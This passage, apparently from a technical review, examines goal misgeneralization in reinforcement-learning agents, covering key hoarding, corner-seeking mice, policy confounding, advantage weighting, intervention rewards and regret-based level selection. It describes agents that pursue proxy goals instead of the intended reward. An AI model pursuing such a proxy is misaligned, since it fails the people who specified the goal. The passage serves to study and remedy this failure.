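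A time penalty also works best in levels with surplus keys. In the example, with three keys and plenty of chests, an agent that alternates between keys and chests and one that collects all the keys first both finish after 60 steps, so they receive the same penalty. With discounting, alternating gives only a slightly higher return, 2.89 against 2.86.

| Remedy | Prediction from the causal analysis | Evidence |
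|---|---|---|
| Moving the keys | Fails | The problem persists with random positions |
| Varying the ratio of keys to chests | Works if surplus keys are common enough | Works at about one level in ten |
| Charging for surplus keys | Helps only in levels that have them | Untested in this game |
| Charging for each step | Helps mainly in levels with surplus keys | Untested in this game |

### Collecting all the keys first

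The agent may have learned a fixed routine of collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, rather than valuing keys for their own sake. Three keys and three chests allow five possible orders, since the agent must have a key in hand for every chest it opens. The routine always uses the order key, key, key, chest, chest, chest. Training may give the agent little reason to abandon it, since the difference between 2.89 and 2.86 is small.

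The published descriptions do not rule this out. An agent following the routine would also collect every key in the test, and it might get stuck at the inventory display because it mistakes the pictures for keys it hasn't collected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure over-collecting by the average number of keys the agent holds. There are at most three chests to open, so holding more than three keys suggests that the agent puts too much weight on keys. But an agent following the routine would hold just as many, so this measure cannot distinguish the two explanations.

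The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) suggests a useful experiment. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway, and a robot that gets beans only to make coffee would skip that step if it already had them.

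To apply this to the maze, an experimenter could start the agent with one key for every chest. An agent that wants keys only for opening chests should then go straight to the chests. If it keeps collecting keys, it either values them or is following the routine. Two further observations would separate these possibilities, preferably with the inventory display hidden:

| What the agent has learned | It starts with enough keys | It holds a key, with a chest nearby and the last key far away | No keys remain in the maze |
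|---|---|---|---|
| To open chests, using keys as a means | Goes to the chests | Opens the chest | Goes to the chests |
| To collect keys only | Collects more keys | Goes to the key | Has no reason to seek chests |
| To value both keys and chests | May collect nearby keys first | Opens the chest | Goes to the chests |
| To collect all keys, then open all chests | Collects more keys | Goes to the key | Goes to the chests |

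The nearby chest must not lie on the way to the key, or the agent would open it in passing. An agent that repeatedly leaves such a chest unopened to get a distant key, but heads directly for the chests once the keys are gone, is probably following the routine. If it wanders instead, it more likely has the goal of collecting keys. Barnett had proposed a broader comparison of the trained agent with two handwritten programs, one to collect keys and the other to open chests as efficiently as possible.

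Starting the agent with keys is the least reliable of these experiments. Ward and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour reveals its intentions, in their sense, if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it still acts optimally after such changes. A network that always started with an empty inventory in training may collect keys when it starts with a full one simply because it did so in training. Changing the distance to a chest or waiting until the keys run out creates situations much closer to those in training.

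## What the agent's own exploration can separate

A reinforcement learner intervenes on its environment by choosing actions, and it observes the results. One could therefore object to the diagnoses so far by arguing that an agent able to experiment should be able to tell a cause of reward from something that merely accompanies it.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make the objection precise. They distinguish online learning, in which an agent learns from its own actions, from offline learning, in which it learns from a record of someone else's. In one of their examples, an athlete's health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. A coach who doesn't know about an injury may misjudge how much shooting helps. The athlete does know, and can compare shots taken in the same state of health. An agent that learns from its own experience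 is in the athlete's position, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. No hidden common cause links its actions to its rewards, and so

P(reward | observations, do(action)) = P(reward | observations, action),

provided that the observations include every direct cause of the action. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, restate the condition: the learner's own observations must be enough to carry out the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that generated the data. Deng and colleagues likewise consider agents especially prone to spurious correlations when they learn offline or see only part of their situation.

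The equation is correct, but its "do" applies only to the action. Schulte and Poupart restrict their analysis to interventions on the agent's actions, although the same mathematics covers interventions on any variable. A CoinRun agent can learn the true effect of moving right in its training levels. To find out whether the coin or the end of the level matters, it would need a different quantity,

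P(reward | do(coin position), action),

and it has no action that sets the coin's position. The generator fixes that before the episode begins.

### What acting reveals in three games

In CoinRun, the agent can run, jump, turn back or stand still. It can discover that stopping one step short of the coin earns nothing, so the reward must depend on the last step. But that step takes the agent to the coin and the end of the level at once. No sequence of actions can separate the two, because default levels never have a coin in the middle.

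The mouse in the corner maze can visit every open square and learn that only one gives a reward. That square is both the upper right corner and the location of the cheese in every training maze, so even a complete search of them all would not show whether the reward depends on the corner or the cheese.

The agent can learn more from acting in the keys-and-chests environment. It can hold a key without opening a chest and observe that it gets no reward. It can also walk up to a chest without a key and find that the chest stays shut. Its own experiments can therefore show that opening chests earns reward and that keys are a means to opening them.

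The agent can't learn what happens when keys are plentiful by exploring training levels, because whatever it does, it never holds more keys than there are closed chests. It can waste a key by letting time run out, but it can't open every chest and have a key left over. This follows from the rules that Langosco and colleagues describe, but they did not test how widely their agents explored.

### Correlations that the agent creates

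The agent's behaviour can also add correlations that the level generator did not produce. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (*Bad Habits*, 2023) call this policy confounding. An agent that has settled on one way of playing keeps seeing the same sequences of events, so features that are unrelated in the game as a whole can become correlated within those sequences.

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it while traveling to the right-hand end of the maze, where it chooses between a green and a purple goal. It can always see its own location. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and -1 for reaching the other, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

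At first, remembering the signal is essential. Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, however, it takes the upper path whenever the signal is green and the lower path whenever it is purple. Its location now reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. This works only because the two paths do not overlap. Suau and colleagues draw the variables for each time step, and their diagram can be condensed to

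location ← first move ← signal → goal that pays

The arrow from the signal to the first move exists only because of the agent's policy. If the agent moves at random, the arrow disappears and location carries no information about the signal.

A small calculation shows how the correlation grows. Suppose that both signals are equally common and that the agent takes the matching path with probability m. Then

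P(green signal | upper path) = m

P(green signal | do(upper path)) = 0.5.

The first probability rises from 0.5 to 1 as the agent improves. The second probability, which applies when an outside force has put the agent on the upper path, never changes.

Suau and colleagues added ice to the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. They trained agents with PPO, the algorithm used in the original CoinRun experiment, and tested them on the icy maze during training. Performance on the ice first improved, then fell as the agents settled on fixed paths. They could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping.

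To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers swapped green for purple in the agents' memory and measured how much their action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, that effect had vanished, while the signal's influence at the starting point had grown.

These results are compatible with the equation for online learning. At each location, the agent can correctly estimate what its next move will earn in the episodes it normally experiences. The estimate fails when ice determines the agent's location, which is an intervention on the location rather than the action.

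### How policy confounding differs from CoinRun

Suau and colleagues contrast their examples with those of Langosco and colleagues, in which, they say, the experimenters deliberately built the correlation into the training environment. In policy confounding, the agent helps to create the correlation. The claim of deliberate design fits the cheese maze better than CoinRun, whose original rules already put the coin at the end, but in both games the correlation exists before the agent takes its first step.

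With a random agent, every CoinRun coin would still be at the end of the level, but in the Frozen T-Maze the agent would often take the upper path after a purple signal. The Frozen T-Maze test uses ice to force the agent onto routes that were always possible in the original maze, whereas the CoinRun test uses levels that the default generator can't produce, such as one with the coin in the middle.

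Suau and colleagues also cite earlier reports of agents that chose their actions by the game's timer or by background clouds. These features track progress through a level as long as the agent always plays it the same way.

Because the agent's narrow experience causes the problem, broader experience can reduce it. PPO learns only from experience gathered by its current policy, while DQN also learns from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of its policy. With its last 100,000 experiences stored, DQN still performed optimally on the icy maze long after it had settled on the best route, but with only the last 10,000 its performance got worse. Continuing to take a random action 10% of the time made up for the smaller store. PPO also kept its performance when random actions replaced 20% of its choices.

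Random actions did not always remove the correlation. They failed in Key2Door, a corridor game in which the agent fetches a key and then opens a door. Adding more noise is not always an option, because it can be dangerous outside a simulator and can change which policy is best. In CoinRun, storing more of the agent's past experience would not help, because every earlier version of the agent also found the coin at the end.

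### Giving rare events more weight

Suau's follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, examines a remedy that many training algorithms already contain. Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, adjust the probability of an action according to a score. The score can be the Q-value, which is the total reward expected after the action. It can also be the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of the agent's situation:

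advantage = Q − V.

In this version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. It always starts near the key in training, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches location 6, next to the door. A network could therefore learn to move right whenever the agent is at location 6, whether or not it has the key. In the test, the agent starts at location 6 without the key, so moving right fails.

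Suppose that the network distinguishes situations only by location. V is then an average over visits to location 6 with and without the key. For an agent that moves at random, V is 0.695. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so its advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. The paper's calculations show how these figures change as the agent improves:

| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
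|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The common case keeps its full score of 1 with Q-values, and the rare mistake scores 0, so it produces no correction. With advantages, the common case hardly changes the network, while the rare mistake produces a strong correction. *Breaking Habits* proves the general result that the size of an advantage is proportional to 1 minus the probability of that combination of situation and action, given what the network keeps track of.

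The table also suggests why noise did not help in the earlier version of Key2Door. Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key by the time it reaches the door, so both the corridor's layout and the agent's habits contribute to the correlation.

In experiments with ten random seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and the changed versions of Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and a third small maze. Agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the changed versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using several paths for each signal, so location never became a reliable substitute for the signal.

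PPO failed in the original study even though its default settings already use advantages. *Breaking Habits* attributes the failure to normalization, a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch of training data and so removes the extra weight on rare events. Consistent with this, agents trained with normalization failed the changed version of Key2Door. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare events, helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the games but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

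Suau designed these small games to expose policy confounding and draws no conclusions about more complex games. Advantages also cannot give more weight to an event that never happens during training, such as finding the coin anywhere but the end of a default CoinRun level.

### Rewarding the agent for testing a causal graph

Random actions and extra weight both rely on the agent meeting informative situations by chance. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* describes a way to make the agent look for them. In its grid world, KeyChest, the agent loses health at every step and must eat food to survive. It also collects keys to open chests, which give reward.

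A separate program learns a causal graph from the agent's experience. It predicts features such as health and the number of keys from their values one step earlier, and draws an arrow wherever one feature has a large weight in predicting another. A handwritten function supplies the features, so the program doesn't have to find them in an image.

In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key when it eats. The researchers also made food sometimes appear in squares that had none. In this setup, the program predicted health best from food and a key together, and it wrongly identified keys as a cause of better health. The agent can expose this error only by using up its key on a chest and then eating without one.

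The researchers tried three "intervention rewards" that encourage such behaviour:

- The loss method rewards the agent for reaching situations that the causal graph predicts badly.
- The edge method tests an arrow from X to Y. If the graph implies that X increases Y, the agent earns X − Y, so it looks for situations with a high X and a low Y.
- The node method rewards the agent for bringing one variable to a chosen value while keeping its other behaviour much the same.

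After each intervention, the program adds the new data to the old and relearns the graph. The researchers compared this procedure with an agent that acts at random and one trained on the game's ordinary reward.

| Layout | Baselines | With intervention rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A: 5 by 5 squares, random positions | Found the correct graph | Not needed |
| B: fixed map, key before food | Almost never found it | Found it more often; the loss method did best |
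| C: 10 by 10 squares, random positions, food near the key and chest far away | Almost never found it | Found it more often |

Training lasted 8,000 episodes in layout B and 50,000 in layout C, and the researchers compared 0, 5 and 20 interventions, with ten runs of each. With the loss and edge methods, more interventions in layout B reduced the median number of episodes needed to find the correct causes of health. The edge and node methods first required choosing the right arrow or variable to test, which became harder with more features, so the researchers did not test these two methods extensively in layout C.

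In theory, if some graph predicts the environment perfectly, random play will eventually include every possible sequence of actions and so reveal that graph. But this can take a long time. If reaching an informative situation takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent will succeed in only one in 2^20 attempts, or about one in a million. In KeyChest, the misleading food also prevents perfect prediction, so a few informative episodes may have too little influence on the graph.

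The experiment measured the accuracy of the graph, not what the agent later pursued, so an agent could help produce a correct graph and still have a habit of collecting keys.

In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that agents can confuse correlation with causation even when they learn online, and that this depends heavily on the policy that collects the data. When exploration was insufficient, the problem affected even algorithms mathematically guaranteed to act near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. They propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting, which avoided this confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

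Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe that strategy as forcing the agent to visit states that challenge correlations it may have learned. Their method instead sets features of a state directly, then checks whether the trained agent fails where an agent trained on fewer features succeeds. This requires control of the simulator, but it doesn't depend on which states the agent can reach. The comparison matters because changing a feature can make the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach.

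### States that the agent can reach

Exploration can separate a proxy from its target only if some sequence of actions leads to a state where they differ. In KeyChest, the agent can get rid of its key before eating, and in the Frozen T-Maze, it can cross to the other path. An exploration reward can make these events more frequent because they are already possible.

Suppose a designer used the edge method in CoinRun to test an arrow from the end of the level to the reward. The agent would learn to get as close to the end as possible without touching the coin. The data would show that being near the end is not enough to earn the reward, but the coin would still be at the end in every level. In the keys-and-chests environment, a similar reward for holding keys without opening chests would teach the agent to hoard keys until time ran out, but it would still never encounter a level with more keys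 than chests.

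## Choosing training levels by regret

An agent can explore only the levels it is given in training, and a second program can choose those levels based on how the agent has done in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in 2025 as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Their program favours levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could. A mouse that always runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so mazes with the cheese away from the corner should appear more often until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

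### Average return and worst-case regret

The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the best achievable return minus the return that π gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. If the cheese in a maze is worth 0.98 and the mouse misses it, the regret is 0.98. If walls seal off the cheese, the regret is zero, because no policy could do better.

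Low return alone would be a poor guide for choosing levels. In one experiment, the researchers chose levels by low return instead of regret. About 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable under most training distributions, compared with 18% of the mazes that the generator produced with cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to play any kind of level well.

Ordinary training seeks the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where the agent is eventually used. In each of these levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C. As before, training may stop within ε of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

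V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < best V(deployment) − βC.

Ordinary training can therefore accept a policy that fails in deployment.

The alternative is to minimize worst-case regret. For each policy, an adversary (the level-choosing program) picks the distribution of levels with the highest regret, and training looks for the policy that makes this figure smallest. The second theorem says that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret satisfies

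V(π, deployment) ≥ best V(deployment) − ε

for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The proof is short. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play each one optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and therefore on all others.

Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, that a corner-seeking mouse loses 0.8 in each of them and nothing elsewhere, and that training tolerates an error of 2%. Then

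average shortfall in training = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

worst-case regret = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Ordinary training can stop at the corner-seeker because its average regret in training, 0.008, is below the tolerance of 0.02. If all deployment levels are distinguishing, the mouse loses 0.8 per level. Minimax training cannot stop at the corner-seeker, because 0.8 is forty times the tolerance. Any policy it can stop at loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever the mix of levels. Ordinary training could rule out this corner-seeker only if the tolerance were below 0.008 or more than 2.5% of training levels were distinguishing.

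The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the regret on its levels is always within 0.05 of the highest possible, the bound in this example rises from 0.02 to 0.07. The researchers also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of optimal on every distribution is an approximate solution to the minimax problem.

Both theorems assume that the agent can see the whole level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows what can go wrong when it can't. The paper combines T-shaped mazes, which give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, with ordinary mazes that give 0.9 or nothing. If the agent cannot see which arm of the T holds the goal, its guesses earn an average reward of 0, and its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. Regret in an ordinary maze never exceeds 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing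 T-mazes and the agent learns nothing about the ordinary ones. The paper proposes a stricter objective under which the agent keeps improving on the remaining levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this unavoidable regret to their bound. The agent sees the full grid in their games, so the term is zero there. It could matter in CoinRun, where a coin may be out of view.

### Replaying and editing levels

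No practical program can search every distribution of levels, so the experiments compared two existing approximations with ordinary training. Ordinary training, also called domain randomization, draws each batch of new levels from a fixed generator.

The simpler approximation, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates. It trains the agent only in the other rounds, using stored levels and updating their regret estimates.

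The second approximation, ACCEL, adds an editing step. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the result if its regret is high. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that this step relies on the assumption that regret changes gradually as a level changes, so a slightly edited copy of a high-regret level should also have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so they could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

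Both methods need an estimate of regret. As *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes, calculating it exactly requires the optimal policy, which is out of reach in complex games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators:

max-latest = highest return ever reached in the level − latest average return

oracle-latest = best possible return in the level − latest average return.

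The first needs only the agent's own record, while the second needs a solver written for the game. The solver finds the shortest path in a cheese maze, and for keys and chests it checks 21,600 collection orders in each level. The oracle stands in for better estimators that might exist in future.

### Three games with different causal diagrams

The researchers wrote three small games on 13-by-13 grids, with a wall on each free square with probability 25%. Two adapt the corner maze and keys and chests. The third, cheese on a dish, loosely follows the yellow-line maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, while touching the dish pays nothing and ends the episode. In ordinary levels, the generator puts both on the same square. Reconstructed from this rule, the causal diagram is

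cheese position ← shared square → dish position.

In distinguishing levels, the generator places the cheese and the dish independently. The image given to the agent encodes the dish six times and the cheese once, which the researchers intended to push the agent slightly towards the proxy.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Source of the proxy | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
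|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Designer restriction | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Common cause | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Reward path | About 10% |

The sources column shows how the causal diagnoses apply to the published generators. The level labels are approximate because random placement sometimes puts the cheese in the corner or behind walls.

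For each game, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. They also checked that low-scoring agents were still capable. These agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or held too many keys.

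### How many distinguishing levels were enough

Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization below the shares in the table, even though the agents had seen the cheese elsewhere. The published settings imply about 6,100 batches of 256 levels in a run of 200 million steps, or roughly 1.56 million levels. With a 1% share, the mouse in the corner maze still misgeneralized after training on about 15,600 mazes with randomly placed cheese, while the other 99% of its experience was compatible with going to the corner.

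In CoinRun, by contrast, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough in 2022. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so CoinRun's threshold could be lower. The two results are compatible because a threshold depends on the game, the network and how close training gets to the optimum. But a designer who applied the 2% figure to the three new games would have failed in two of them.

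In an extra experiment, robustness depended heavily on how many times the image encoded the dish. With one copy instead of six, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Additional copies made the agent much more likely to misgeneralize. The causal diagram is the same in every version, so it cannot predict how many distinguishing levels the agent needs.

No theory can yet predict the number. *Math for AI safety* (2026) poses this as an open problem, using a one-dimensional CoinRun in which a small network learns to imitate optimal play. "Move right" and "go to the coin" fit the default levels equally well, but a small share of episodes have the coin at a random position. Even in this setting, researchers have to train the network to find out which rule it applies to new levels.

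Ordinary training worked a little better when it ran for longer. In cheese on a dish with a 0.1% share, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should reduce ε, but with diminishing returns.

Choosing levels by regret lowered the thresholds in most cases. In the corner maze, every regret-based method prevented the problem at a 1% share, and some worked at smaller shares. The replayed levels contained a higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied, as the theory predicts. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, a run of 200 million steps would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels from the generator,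 so nearly all the agent's practice on such levels must have come from replay and edited copies. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was the least robust combination overall.

The researchers moved the cheese to each available position in a single maze, giving 122 levels, and found positions where some otherwise successful agents missed it. There were generally fewer such positions when training used better methods or more distinguishing levels.

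They also confined the displaced cheese to a square region around the corner, much as in the 2022 corner sweep, and tested the agents with cheese placed anywhere. Ordinary training did poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods still increased the proportion of distinguishing levels, and their agents sometimes learned to find cheese outside the region.

### Missing levels and misleading estimates

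If the generator produces no distinguishing levels, replay cannot select any. The main version of ACCEL failed for the same reason, since its edits only turned ordinary levels into other ordinary levels. The second theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the adversary can choose any level in the set, including levels the generator never produces.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four editing rules to see how much this restriction mattered. The rules differ in what happens to the cheese, or to the numbers of keys and chests:

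- The main version leaves these features unchanged, so each edited copy of a distinguishing level remains distinguishing.
- A second version resets them after every edit, using the original share α. With α = 1%, about 99 of 100 copies of a distinguishing level become ordinary again. This version did worse than the first.
- A third version mixes the two. About 35% of edited levels keep the original features, and its results fell in between.
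- A fourth version resets the features without regard to α, for example by moving the cheese to a random square. It filled the store with distinguishing levels even when the generator supplied none.

The fourth version prevented goal misgeneralization at α = 0, but it no longer relied on selection alone. It also moved the cheese, which intervenes on the cheese's position as randomized placement does, and then used regret to decide which of the new levels to keep.

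The keys-and-chests environment exposed a different weakness. With the max-latest estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training and did not increase the share of distinguishing levels, because the estimator can detect a missed opportunity only if the agent has taken it at least once. In the cheese maze, one lucky visit to the cheese is enough. If a mouse earned 0.98 on that visit and now averages 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.88.

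Good play in a level with ten keys and three chests is much harder to find by accident. In the earlier example with 10 steps between objects and a limit of 128 steps, the best return was about 2.89, but a mouse that first collected every key earned 1.78. If it has always played this way, then

max-latest = 1.78 − 1.78 = 0

oracle-latest = 2.89 − 1.78 ≈ 1.1.

By the max-latest estimate, the level appears mastered, so there is no reason to replay it. Editing can make such errors worse because it creates more versions of the levels with high estimates. ACCEL did well in this game with the oracle, so the problem was the estimate, not choosing levels by regret.

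The problem extends beyond this game. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates used in practice did not correlate with true regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates miss challenging levels and that this worsens in larger environments. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which identified such levels better in their experiments. They aimed to improve general performance, so the estimate's effect on proxies like surplus keys remains an open question.

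Another option is to choose levels by learnability, which is highest when the agent succeeds some of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses this score in place of regret. Computing learnability doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but choosing levels this way might miss those that expose a firmly established proxy goal. A mouse that always walks past the cheese never succeeds in a distinguishing maze, so the maze would have low learnability despite its high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

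### Distinguishing levels that arrive late

An adversary that reacts to the agent's mistakes may increase the share of distinguishing levels only after the agent has started to follow the proxy. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this timing could matter, although neither chose levels by regret.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of them to find a different object, and tested 108 agents on pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A mouse that first learns about the corner and only later meets cheese elsewhere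 is in a similar position, except that its target is the cheese throughout, while the agents' target changed between stages.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that seeking the corner can also be a temporary stage in training. They removed the inner walls from the corner maze and placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of episodes. In a typical run at 60%, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left corner, collecting the cheese if it could on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Stopping training early would have left a corner-seeking agent, despite the large share of levels that distinguished the two goals.

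Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs regret against complexity. It prefers a simpler policy until the number of episodes n reaches a critical value given by

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

The measured complexity rose by roughly 200, from about 126 in the second stage to 329 in the last. If the corner-seeker's extra regret averages 0.008, as in the example with a 1% share, the critical number is about 317,000 episodes. If every level is distinguishing and the extra regret is 0.8, it falls to about 1,900. This calculation combines figures from different settings, and the link between the idealized learner and real training is unproven. Still, it suggests why concentrating training on high-regret levels could shorten the time spent on the proxy.

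### Selection against the proxy

In causal terms, choosing levels by regret is deliberate selection. For cheese on a dish, with an agent that goes to the dish, the diagram is

cheese position → regret ← dish position

regret → level replayed.

This has the same form as the filter in the ten-column game, but the filter kept levels in which the two positions matched, and this method favours levels in which they differ. It counteracts the generator's correlation by selecting in the opposite direction. Suppose that 1% of generated levels are distinguishing and the method replays each of these 100 times as often as an ordinary level. Their share in training becomes

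0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99) ≈ 50%.

Selecting levels this way could overcorrect and teach the mouse that the cheese is never in the corner. A fixed set of levels carries this risk. For example, agents trained only on levels with surplus keys did worse when keys were scarce. Choosing levels by regret corrects for this, because if the mouse began to neglect cheese in the corner, its regret in those mazes would rise and the method would replay them more often.

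Regret can be used to choose levels without knowing where the correlation came from. It depends only on the reward and the agent's performance, and the same procedure worked for a designer restriction, a common cause and a reward path when its regret estimates were accurate. The training constraints that Kaur and colleagues studied, by contrast, had to match the causal source. Choosing levels by regret also doesn't require a list of possible proxies. The experimenters who tested it knew the proxies in advance, but they used this knowledge to build the games and measure the results, not to choose which levels to replay.

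Knowing the source still helps get distinguishing levels into the set, because it shows which edits can create them. For example, an edit must move the cheese independently of the dish or change the ratio of keys to chests, since moving walls alone would never be enough.

Regret also doesn't measure how serious a shortfall is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that comparing an outcome with the best possible result cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a harmful one. Suppose the best policy earns 1 in each of two levels and the agent earns 0.2, so its regret is 0.8 in both. If the outcome without any agent would have been worth 0 in one level and 0.9 in the other, the agent has improved the first level and damaged the second. A designer who cares most about preventing damage would also need to compare the agent's result with the outcome without an agent.

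Finally, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels, where the designer may have thought about it least. For example, in a version of the yellow-line maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that goes to the gem has high regret if the designer rewards reaching lines, and none if the designer rewards reaching yellow objects. Choosing levels by regret would strengthen whichever goal the designer wrote into the reward, including one written by mistake.

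## When no training level separates proxy and target

Choosing levels by regret works only if some level can separate the proxy from the target, or if an editing rule can create such a level. No default CoinRun level separates them, because the coin is always at the end. Shah and colleagues spread coins over the last 20% of the level, which separates the two in levels where the coin lies short of the wall.

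### The argument from faithfulness

Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, argue that an agent cannot generalize correctly from the default levels. They gave this tutorial for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members apply causal diagrams to AI safety. Their argument has three steps:

1. The coin's position causes the reward, but the training data show no statistical dependence between the two.
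2. It is therefore impossible to learn the causal graph from the data.
3. An agent that cannot learn the graph cannot generalize to levels with the coin elsewhere.

The first step describes a failure of faithfulness, the condition that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. An arrow from X to Y should then produce an association between them, whatever other variables one holds fixed, but effects that cancel exactly can hide the arrow. Suppose extra saws kill the character more often, but the generator also shortens levels with extra saws by just enough to compensate. Saws would then affect the reward along two paths and still be independent of it.

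In CoinRun, the training data cannot reveal the arrow from the coin's position to the reward, because the coin is always at the end of the level. Its position relative to the level's length is therefore constant, and a constant cannot be associated with anything. Its absolute position does vary and may correlate with the reward, since the character has more chances to die in a long level, but it adds no information once we know where the level ends. With that qualification, the first step is correct.

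The second step needs more than a failure of faithfulness. Many algorithms for learning causal graphs assume faithfulness, but other assumptions can sometimes take its place. The ten-column game shows why they don't help here. Compare two reward rules for the common-cause program:

coin rule: reward = 1 if the character jumps in the coin's column

flag rule: reward = 1 if the character jumps in the flag's column.

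The coin and the flag share a column in every level, so both rules give the same reward for every jump. An agent that tried all ten columns in a billion levels would collect the same data under either rule, so no algorithm could determine from these data which rule produced them.

### What a robust agent has learned

The third step relies on a theorem about local interventions from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as putting the coin in column 4 or shifting it three columns to the left. A mixture applies one of several such interventions, chosen at random with set probabilities. If an agent responds optimally to every mixture, then for almost all tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, its responses are enough to reconstruct the causal graph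 and the probabilities of all variables that influence the reward.

A version of the ten-column game in the dark shows how this works. The agent sees neither object, but the programmer announces every change to the game. Suppose that the shared column K is 7 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.1, and each of the other columns with probability 0.075. The best jump is then column 7. Now the programmer puts the coin in column 4 with probability q and otherwise leaves the game alone:

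P(coin in column 4) = q + 0.1(1 − q)

P(coin in column 7) = 0.3(1 − q).

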